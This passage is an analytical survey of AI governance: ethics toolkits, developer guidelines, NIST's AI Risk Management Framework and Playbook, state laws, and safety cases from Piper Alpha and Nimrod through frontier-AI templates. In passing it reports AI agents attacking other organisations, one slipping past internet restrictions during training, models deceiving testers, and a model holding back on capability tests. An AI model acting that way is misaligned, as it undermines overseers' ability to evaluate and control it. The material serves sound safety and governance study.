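Toolkit makers could reply that Wong and colleagues are criticising them for not doing a different job. Engineers cannot correct a disparity they have not measured, so software that measures it is useful. A company is unlikely to distribute a toolkit that explains how to organise a walkout. A small firm with no ethics staff can use a general toolkit because its makers did not tailor it to another organisation. Wong and colleagues accept part of this. They do not want practitioners to abandon toolkits, and they note that describing ethics as a business risk can win it staff and money. Some makers also admit the limits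 of their tools. IBM acknowledges in the documentation for AI Fairness 360, its software for measuring bias, that the metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in every situation.

The reply is convincing for measurement software but weaker for guides whose makers call consulting communities essential but don't explain how to do it. However, Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' texts, not the people using them. A capable team may well combine a narrow tool with its own knowledge of who should be involved.

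### Newer guidelines from practitioners

Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) wrote *RAI Guidelines* for managers and designers as well as engineers. They took techniques from 17 research papers, refined them with ten AI researchers and engineers and four experts on standards, and checked them against the EU's AI Act and international standards. The resulting 22 guidelines state what to do but leave out how to do it, so that people in different jobs can use them. Fourteen employees of a large technology company tried them in an interactive tool and said the guidelines made them reflect on ethical questions early in development.

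Practitioners still had much the same problem in 2026 as in 2019. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) cites a survey from that year in which people had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. It proposes a training course with a three-hour session in which groups of up to seven people use a checklist to find the problems in a realistic case, then choose from a separate list of technical and organisational measures. To discourage box-ticking, the trainers tell participants that neither list is complete and have them debate which problems are most serious. The course provides some of the instruction that a document alone leaves out, but it requires a trainer and three hours of participants' time.

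*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent project, addresses a different kind of responsibility, with guidelines for software engineers who use AI in their own work. In 2025 the researchers invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey and got 860 valid responses. Two open questions asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers grouped the answers into 105 narrow guidelines, then merged these into 35. Twelve experienced developers and five outside researchers reviewed the wording.

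About a year later, 258 other developers rated the guidelines. Of these, 217 worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Leaving out those who were unsure, an average of 92 per cent said a guideline was clear, 91 per cent said it applied to their work and 89 per cent said they wanted to adopt it. The table gives four examples.

| Guideline, in brief | Relevant to my work | Want to adopt it |
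|---|---|---|
| AI should ask for clarification instead of guessing | 99% | 98% |
| AI must not certify the quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |
| AI should label what it has produced | 95% | 81% |
| Limit AI's role in mentoring | 64% | 61% |

The high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Few developers would oppose an AI system asking when it is unsure. Choudhuri and colleagues also acknowledge that developers who want to adopt a practice may not keep it up under a deadline. Only 8.3 per cent of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and only one of the five other companies approached, Pfizer, took part. Participants could say yes only if they agreed with every part of a guideline, so a "no" is hard to interpret. For example, some who rejected limits on AI in planning wanted it to make more decisions, while some who rejected a guideline on automating routine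 messages wanted no AI in their communication.

The disagreements may be more useful than the averages. On labelling, some developers said they reviewed code better when they knew AI had written it. Others thought a label would let people blame the AI for their own mistakes. A committee of experts might have recommended labels without hearing that objection.

These guidelines also make more realistic assumptions about their users than many of the ethics toolkits did. A developer usually doesn't need a manager's permission to check the AI's sources or have it deliver code in small pieces. Some guidelines still need the organisation's backing, such as the one that forbids AI from changing live systems on its own.

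None of these studies measured whether the guidance improved a product. Constantinides and colleagues reported users' impressions, Prégent and Grinbaum ran pilot training sessions, and Choudhuri and colleagues collected ratings. Karen Boyd's 2021 study came a little closer. It found that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues in training data, which is only the first step towards fixing them. To test a fairness checklist properly, researchers would have to recruit many teams, give the checklist to a random subset of them, and then measure error rates for each demographic group in the products all the teams released. Companies would have to open their unfinished products to outsiders, which probably explains why such trials are rare.

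The guidelines for software engineers should be easier to test. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest turning them into "skills", files of instructions that an AI coding agent loads before it starts a task. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without the file and count the faults in its code. Choudhuri and colleagues leave the effect on developers' work to future research.

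## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Playbook

The fairness checklist let each team set its own criteria. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) leaves a similar choice to whole organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, published it for anyone who builds, buys or uses AI, in any industry. The framework lists 72 outcomes that a well-run organisation should achieve, such as having tested a system for safety. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for achieving each one.

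### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress ordered the work in the defence authorisation act for 2021, which directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. Since NIST could not make anybody use the framework, it needed companies to choose to use it. Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the work, promised that every draft would be based on outside input. According to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), she thought this could also lead more organisations to adopt the framework.

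According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency issued a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper in December, and two drafts in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops during the process. NIST reported that more than 800 people joined the first day of one workshop. The concept paper proposed a structure similar to NIST's existing frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST released the final text on 26 January 2023 and the first complete Playbook two months later. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* credits more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

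Some of the wording changed between the second draft and the final version. One passage deals with conflicts between goals, as when protecting privacy makes a system less accurate. In the draft, NIST's options were recalibrating the system, reducing its impact or removing it from production. In the final version, an organisation can remove it "from design, development, production, or use", and the list also includes "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls". The draft also had organisations put testing processes in place. The final version describes these processes as "objective, repeatable, or scalable", and the "or" means that a test nobody can repeat still fits the description.

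The text does not show which comments led to these changes. Such changes are to be expected when drafters try to satisfy 240 organisations, since adding a word to a list is easier than refusing a contributor. But the revisions also added a substantive warning, absent from the draft passage, that people may need to develop new kinds of measurement.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Each function has several categories, and each category has subcategories, which state the outcomes.

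| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2.3) |
| Map | Establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) |
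| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 4 | 22 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias (MEASURE 2.11) |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, and does it | 4 | 13 | Someone is responsible for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4) |

Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then Map, but allows any order once a governance structure exists. Organisations may use only some of the categories. NIST does not rank the 72 outcomes, so a small company that can address only ten has to decide for itself which ten matter most.

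The framework's firmest instruction is in the explanatory chapters, outside the four functions. If a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. This resembles the promise to pause in the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy. However, NIST does not explain how to recognise a catastrophic risk, and the organisation decides for itself whether it has to stop.

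### One subcategory: MEASURE 2.6 on safety

Under MEASURE 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates its system for the safety risks it identified under MAP. Before deployment, the organisation shows that the system is safe, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" and that the system can fail safely, particularly when used beyond its limits. Its safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times for failures. NIST takes its definition of safety from an international technical specification: under defined conditions, the system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

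Suppose a company is building software that reads hospital records and warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In tests it catches 92 of 100 cases. Whether that is safe enough depends on the risk tolerance, which MEASURE 2.6 mentions but does not specify. Under MAP 1.5, the company is supposed to determine its own. NIST writes in the explanatory chapters that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that organisations should define a reasonable one where no law or professional rule applies. The Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.6 refers readers to the Manage function, where NIST again recommends existing rules or, failing those, the organisation's own plans. An engineer who follows these references is sent back to the company's managers, who may already have seen the test results and can then set the requirement at 90 cases.

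They could compare the software with nurses working unaided, but NIST notes that such human baselines are hard to establish, partly because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

The Playbook is more specific about methods. Its section on this function, *Measure*, has an explanation, suggested actions, documentation questions and references for each subcategory. The table applies the main suggestions for MEASURE 2.6 to the sepsis software.

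| Suggested action | With the sepsis software | What the engineer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test the system in likely scenarios and beyond its known limits, with help from domain experts | Try it on records from a hospital with different equipment | Which scenarios to test, and how far performance may fall |
| Test it in conditions like those of past incidents and near misses | Recreate a reported failure of a similar product | Which incidents are similar enough to count |
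| Use chaos engineering, which means disrupting a system on purpose to see how it responds | Cut off the laboratory results halfway through | Whether failing safely means alerting the staff, switching off or carrying on with less data |
| Monitor performance in real time and collect safety statistics | Record downtime, response times and injuries | How to find out about patients the software missed |
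| Practise the plan for responding to incidents | Rehearse a shutdown during a night shift | How fast is fast enough |
| Compare the results with the risk tolerance | Review the eight missed cases | The tolerance itself |

These suggestions are useful, especially for a team that would otherwise test only on clean data. An experienced safety engineer would already know most of them, and a beginner would need other sources to carry out any of them.

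The entry then lists five questions for the organisation to answer in its records: what testing it did, how fully it documented the system's development and testing, whether it made the system auditable, whether independent third parties can audit it, and whether outsiders have a way to report problems. The question about testing also appears, in nearly the same words, under several other subcategories. None of the five covers the central requirement of MEASURE 2.6, that the remaining risk be within the tolerance, so a company could answer them all thoroughly without addressing it.

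Of the eight references, two are collections of AI incidents and two are about chaos engineering, including Netflix's tool Chaos Monkey. The others cover topics such as reliable machine learning and ways of monitoring models. These references suit the sepsis software reasonably well, but are less helpful to a company whose language model might explain how to make a weapon or might deceive the people testing it. The Playbook does cite research on attacking language models to expose harmful behaviour, but under MEASURE 1.1, where someone looking up safety might not see it.

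### The Generative AI Profile

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, each of which applies the functions to one industry, technology or use. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a profile on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. A public working group advised NIST, which limited the group to four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (ways of showing where a text or image came from). The profile's suggested actions mostly address these four subjects.

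NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It describes 12 risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. They include help with chemical and biological weapons, "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehoods), leaks of private data, and damage to "information integrity", which includes misinformation. The profile lists about 200 actions under the framework's subcategories and labels each with the risks it addresses.

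Under MEASURE 2.6, for example, the profile suggests checking how a system handles requests that could help someone carry out cyber-attacks or create weapons, and regularly testing whether users can get around its safeguards. A company building a chatbot can learn much more from this than from the original entry, but it still has to decide how many such requests to try, how hard testers should work at rephrasing them, and how many failures to accept.

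### The unfinished guidance on misuse

NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, mainly for the companies that first develop large general-purpose models. It covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to build a weapon, attack computer networks or produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It sets seven objectives, from identifying the risks to disclosing how the company manages them, and has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

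It asks developers to consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. A model that repeats instructions found in any library adds little risk. Existing tools may serve a criminal better than the model, and controls on dangerous materials may prevent more harm than any safeguard in the software.

The draft is also more open than most practical guidance about how little anyone knew. Before listing its objectives, it describes seven problems with achieving them. Inexpensive early tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm. Few methods exist for judging whether safeguards would hold up under real conditions, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords them. A footnote adds that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. A developer who reads these caveats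 will know not to treat a passed test as proof of safety.

The guidance appears never to have been finished. The institute issued the second draft in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same month. In March 2026 the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed the guidance as a draft, with a comment deadline of 15 March 2025. The government has since renamed the institute twice, and its staff have written other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes another, which sets out ten practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls.

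### What the White House wanted removed

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST announced this in a notice above the online copy of its *Executive Summary*.

If NIST reads the order narrowly, it could rewrite a few passages of the 2023 text and leave the rest alone. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the 72 subcategories or in the chapters that introduce them, but diversity does. The heading of GOVERN 3 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. If NIST reads the order more broadly, it could also remove MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, and change the section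 on information integrity in the Generative AI Profile.

Supporters of the order can argue that NIST had put contested social goals into technical guidance, and that an elected government is entitled to remove them. NIST gave a practical reason for including diverse teams: they share ideas and assumptions more openly and so notice problems others miss. It cited no study for this in the passage, but the reason is plausible. Joy Buolamwini, for example, discovered that face-recognition software failed on darker skin after it failed on her. Deleting GOVERN 3 would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which is unrelated to diversity and covers who oversees AI systems and how people and AI divide the work.

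Either way, the dispute shows that a list of risks reflects political decisions as well as research. The government changed between 2023 and 2025 without any change in the evidence on biased systems. Readers of a revised framework may not realise that anything is missing, although NIST has promised to record every change in a version table.

NIST had not released a revised framework by August 2026, when its website still described the revision as in progress. The old wording on diversity was still online in July. The delay also affects the Playbook, which NIST had planned to update about twice a year. According to Wiley's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST had said there would be "no final version". NIST now says it will update the Playbook only after revising the framework. Engineers are therefore working from suggestions written mostly in 2022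 and 2023, before companies widely used AI agents that act on their own.

### How voluntary guidance can become a legal defence

A legislature can give voluntary guidance legal force by protecting companies that follow it. If the state sues a company, the company can cite its compliance as a defence. Legislators do not have to write technical rules themselves, and companies know in advance what will count in their favour.

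Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. One of its defences requires a company both to have discovered the violation through its own internal review and to substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework.

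The Texas defence requires substantial compliance with guidance that NIST wrote as optional. NIST tells Playbook users to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them, and the profile's actions are also only suggestions. A court would have to decide what substantial compliance means. If it accepts almost any selection of actions, the defence does little for the public, and if it requires most of the 200, the suggestions become something close to rules. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can also change what Texas companies need to do to qualify for the defence by revising the profile.

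Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have relied on the framework more heavily. It would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination in AI systems that affect decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies that found and corrected a violation would have had a defence if they otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable one. Industry objected to the cost, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a law replacing it, so the 2024 act will never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

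The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it, drops the duties to manage risk and assess impact. Instead, companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad, they must also explain it and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must give their customers documentation covering intended uses, types of training data and known limitations, much as a model card does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes a 60-day period for correcting some violations, but mentions no defence for following a framework. Companies that adopted NIST's framework because of the Colorado act no longer have that reason to use it.

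### Evidence of adoption and effect

NIST publishes examples of organisations using the framework, and other groups have rewritten it for their own readers. Many users apparently want something shorter and more definite than NIST was willing to write. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, condensed the suggested actions for Manage into seven recommendations in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. One of them is to decommission systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. Airia, a software vendor, published checklists for all four functions in *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026), although NIST insists that the Playbook is not a checklist. Airia observed that people tire most at Measure, because AI systems have no fixed specification to test against.

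None of this shows how many organisations changed how they work. It would be hard to measure this with a survey, because a company that applies all 72 subcategories and one that applies three can both truthfully say they use the framework. Use of the surgical checklist was easier to measure, because researchers could watch operations and count the items a team completed.

Evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer is weaker still. In 2023 NIST promised to work with others to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure real improvements in AI systems, and to share the results. It also encouraged organisations to do their own evaluations. In January 2026 it published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), so methods for evaluating this kind of work were apparently still at the proposal stage. A proper study could compare similar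 organisations that adopted the framework at different times, as the Norwegian surgeons did with their departments. It would need an agreed list of incidents to count, but companies rarely have to report theirs.

### Vagueness and flexibility

Critics can fairly call the framework vague. Two companies could both follow MEASURE 2.6, get the same test results for identical sepsis software and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. A careless company can produce much the same paperwork as a careful one and, after an accident, show investigators that it followed federal guidance.

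NIST had good reasons not to set limits on AI risk. No single threshold could apply to both a system that detects sepsis, where a missed case can kill someone, and one that recommends films. NIST also acknowledged that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, so precise limits would have seemed more rigorous than they were. General wording has also helped the framework last. The framework came out two months after ChatGPT, and its four functions still make sense for systems that hardly existed then.

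Drafters can be specific even when they lack data. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health committee set exact containment levels for recombinant DNA with hardly any data on the hazards. It could do this because it dealt with one technique and wrote for a funding agency that could impose conditions. NIST was writing for every industry and had no such power, and companies might have ignored a stricter document.

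The case for flexibility therefore depends on more specific guidance for particular uses, and NIST has produced little of it so far. It finished the Generative AI Profile but apparently abandoned the guidance on misuse. In April 2026, its profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, was still only a concept note, according to NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

NIST could also have made risk tolerance more useful without setting it. It already tells organisations to document their tolerance (MAP 1.5) and the remaining risks to buyers and users (MANAGE 1.4). It could have added that they should choose the tolerance before testing and publish it with the results. A hospital comparing two sepsis programs could then see how many missed cases each company was prepared to accept.

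## Safety cases, which ask for an argument instead of a completed list

Under NIST's framework, a company can decide how much risk to accept and simply record the decision. A company that writes a safety case has to defend that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In some industries, a company may not operate until a regulator accepts the argument. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s. Offshore oil companies adopted them later, after a disaster, and researchers began adapting the method to the most capable AI models in about 2024.

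### Piper Alpha and the move away from prescribed rules

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Engineers had originally designed the platform for oil, and its fire walls could hold back a fire but not a blast. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire, and 167 people died.

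Offshore safety law at the time consisted largely of prescriptive rules, which specify equipment or procedures. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gives electrical codes as an example. Inspectors can easily check whether a platform has the required fire walls, but they are less likely to ask whether the walls still suit a platform that now handles gas, or what happens if neighbouring platforms don't stop pumping.

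Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case identifying its platform's major hazards and showing how it controlled them. This became law in 1992. Cullen also favoured goal-based rules, which set a result to achieve, such as keeping the risk from fire as low as reasonably practicable. The operator, which knows the platform best, then has to think about how its parts interact. But someone has to judge the operator's argument, and that takes more skill than checking that a required wall is there.

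Accident records have not settled which approach is safer. Leveson (2011) wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore oil is dangerous work under any rules, so comparing it with other industries shows little about the effect of regulation. The United States did not require safety cases offshore when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Comparing one industry before and after a rule change is also difficult, because governments tend to change the rules after a disaster, when everyone is being more careful anyway.

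### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a power company's network". Evidence is something people can check, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. In a decomposition, the writer splits a broad claim into smaller ones, for example by listing the ways a model could help an attacker and addressing each. In a substitution, the writer replaces a claim that is impossible to test directly with a similar, testable one. For example, a developer cannot observe every future attack, so it claims instead that the model fails a set of hacking exercises. Each step depends on an assumption, which the writer states as a side-claim. The decomposition works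 only if the list is complete, and the substitution works only if the exercises resemble real attacks.

Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called goals and appear in rectangles, with the main goal at the top. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy for breaking the goal down, and arrows lead from there to smaller goals. Each branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which names a piece of evidence. Other shapes to the side hold context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow shows support and another links to this background information, so a reader can trace any claim down to its evidence or notice that it has none.

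### A small example: showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote their template for an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. They chose cyber-attacks because researchers understood those risks relatively well. The developer first describes a specific danger, naming an attacker, a means of harm and a target. It then picks tasks that stand in for the real attack and measures how well the model does them.

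One of their examples is a technical non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot do this. In GSN, that claim is the top goal. The context is that customers will use the model over the internet and cannot download it. A developer cannot recall a model that people have copied, so an open release needs an argument that covers risks further in the future. The strategy is to compare the model with human apprentices on 50 hacking tasks. In this invented case, the apprentices solve 20 tasks on average and the model solves 12. Three smaller goals support the top goal.

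| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the risk | Security experts chose the tasks from known kinds of attack | Real attacks need skills the tasks leave out, or the model makes a new kind of attack possible |
| The developer tested the model at its full ability | Testers gave the model suitable tools and one attempt at each task | Attackers try repeatedly or write better prompts, or the model recognised the test and held back |
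| The margin is sufficient | The model solved 12 tasks and the apprentices 20 | The gap is due to chance, or better tools soon close it |

To make the first sub-claim manageable, Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest attacks. If a model cannot help with those, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. This reasoning is more plausible for people, who usually learn simple skills before difficult ones, than for AI models, which can fail at easy tasks and succeed at harder ones. A list of known attacks also cannot cover new kinds, so Goemans and colleagues would have the developer show that it can respond to these effectively, watch for them after release and revise the safety case if they appear.

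The second sub-claim depends heavily on how the testers ran the tests, which has its own practice documents. For example, the number of attempts can change the result. If the model had a 24 per cent chance of completing each task and each attempt were independent, three attempts per task would raise its expected score from 12 to 28, well above the apprentices' score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but retrying takes an attacker very little effort.

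A result of 12 successes in 50 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 14 to 37 per cent. The apprentices averaged 40 per cent, so the margin is small, and their average is itself an estimate. Goemans and colleagues' example claim, that a model did not score higher than the apprentices, would leave no margin at all. They use a qualitative limit on risk because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they leave others to decide what risk is acceptable, as NIST did with its risk tolerance. In a safety case, readers can at least see which claims depend on that decision.

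The conclusion holds only if all three sub-claims are true. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of each, and thinks they could fail independently, should be only about 73 per cent sure of the conclusion. People can easily miss this when every branch of a diagram ends in a circle, because the argument looks complete.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but warns that it might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems. An inability argument also no longer holds once the model gains the ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI can hardly argue that its most capable models are unable to attack a computer network.

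### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the inquiry, BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

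Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led that inquiry. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and discussed them again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40 per cent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the fatal one. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes lay close together.

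Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's description of the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Assembling the evidence became a "tick-box" exercise for people who already believed the aircraft was safe. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s could have alerted them to the danger, but engineers had come to regard the leaks as normal.

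Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The consultants who wrote them had not always seen the aircraft, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors paid more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the argument was sound. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that people find false comfort in complexity.

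Witnesses at Lord Cullen's 2001 inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described similar problems. They said that railway companies left their safety cases to outside consultants and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. This evidence makes it hard to blame the Nimrod failure on one careless contractor, although one inquiry into one aircraft cannot show how often safety cases fail this badly.

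Even so, Haddon-Cave did not recommend a return to prescribed rules. He called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for front-line crews, and to keep them short. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, similarly thought people should use a safety case to argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and to identify where more work is needed.

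### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

According to the review, competent work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Leveson blames the assignment itself, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once they have enough. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her argument that regulators also adopt this mindset instead of acting as adversaries to the people presenting the evidence. The result can be what MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing arguments for safety and do little to achieve it.

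Peter Ladkin, another member of the list, objected, asking why such a serious bias did not badly affect the industry engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf. The question is fair, but those engineers check designs against detailed regulations, so they have more to work from than the applicant's argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that companies only write them at the end of a project, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. Their concession carries some weight because Habli studies and teaches the method.

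One remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the safety case. Kelly observed that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that these skills are too often missing. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. Besides independence, a reviewer needs expertise, access to the system and a reason to look for faults.

Another remedy is to record doubts in the safety case itself. Goemans and colleagues call these defeaters, meaning reasons why the evidence may not support a claim. In the hacking example, one defeater would be that an attacker can make many attempts. If the developer can't answer it, the person deciding whether to release the model can at least see that. A team can fill the safety case with defeaters that are easy to answer, which is another reason to have an outsider write some.

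A recorded doubt, like a failed item on a surgical checklist, is useful only if someone with authority acts on it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees emailed top executives with concerns about how the company monitored its models during testing. According to the article, the executives ignored them, and months later OpenAI's models attacked other organisations. These warnings were not part of a safety case. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

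### Whether templates bring back the checklist

The 2024 template covered one kind of risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out reusable parts for safety cases about AI systems in general. It distinguishes three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, including test results, expert opinion and data from everyday use. It also provides four patterns, or ready-made lines of argument, for common problems.

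One pattern is for systems whose output has no agreed right answer, such as software that evaluates bids for government contracts. A company can argue that such a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This is often the only comparison available, but as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody formally certified many of those older systems. Another pattern is for systems that keep changing. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may update it without notice, and the tests in the safety case then describe a model no longer in use.

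Lee and colleagues also envisage software for safety cases. One program would help developers draft a safety case and would update it after each round of testing. Another would help government reviewers check that it was complete, consistent and in line with standards. A third would store approved cases for comparison. These programs should make safety cases cheaper and easier to keep current, which would address one of Haddon-Cave's complaints. They could also worsen another problem he criticised, that documents followed the same mechanical format and always concluded that the equipment was safe. A busy reviewer can confirm in seconds that every claim has evidence attached, but may need days to judge whether the evidence proves the claim.

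The argument for templates is that most AI developers have never written a safety case, and starting from a blank page would not make them think harder. A good template, like the discussion prompts in the fairness checklist, also includes questions that are difficult to answer with a tick, such as why the hacking tasks resemble real attacks. Lee and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that not every safety case has to fit them.

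Templates bring back a checklist of headings, which does little harm if the reasoning under them is new. The danger is that a company copies the reasoning too. A reviewer could check for this by asking whether a passage would read the same if it were about a different model. If it would, probably nobody has thought about this particular model. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on an AI system for evaluating government tenders. A case study like this can show that the template is usable, but not that people who use it find more hazards than people who write freely.

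### What developers had promised by late 2026

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could report only that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "expressed interest" in safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, went further. It appeared a week after one of OpenAI's agents slipped past internet restrictions during training, and it states that "structured safety documentation" should be required before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for how well it does tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

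The guidelines include some of the remedies for confirmation bias. According to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety argument must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and the training team must reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is answerable for the safety argument in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected training takes effect.

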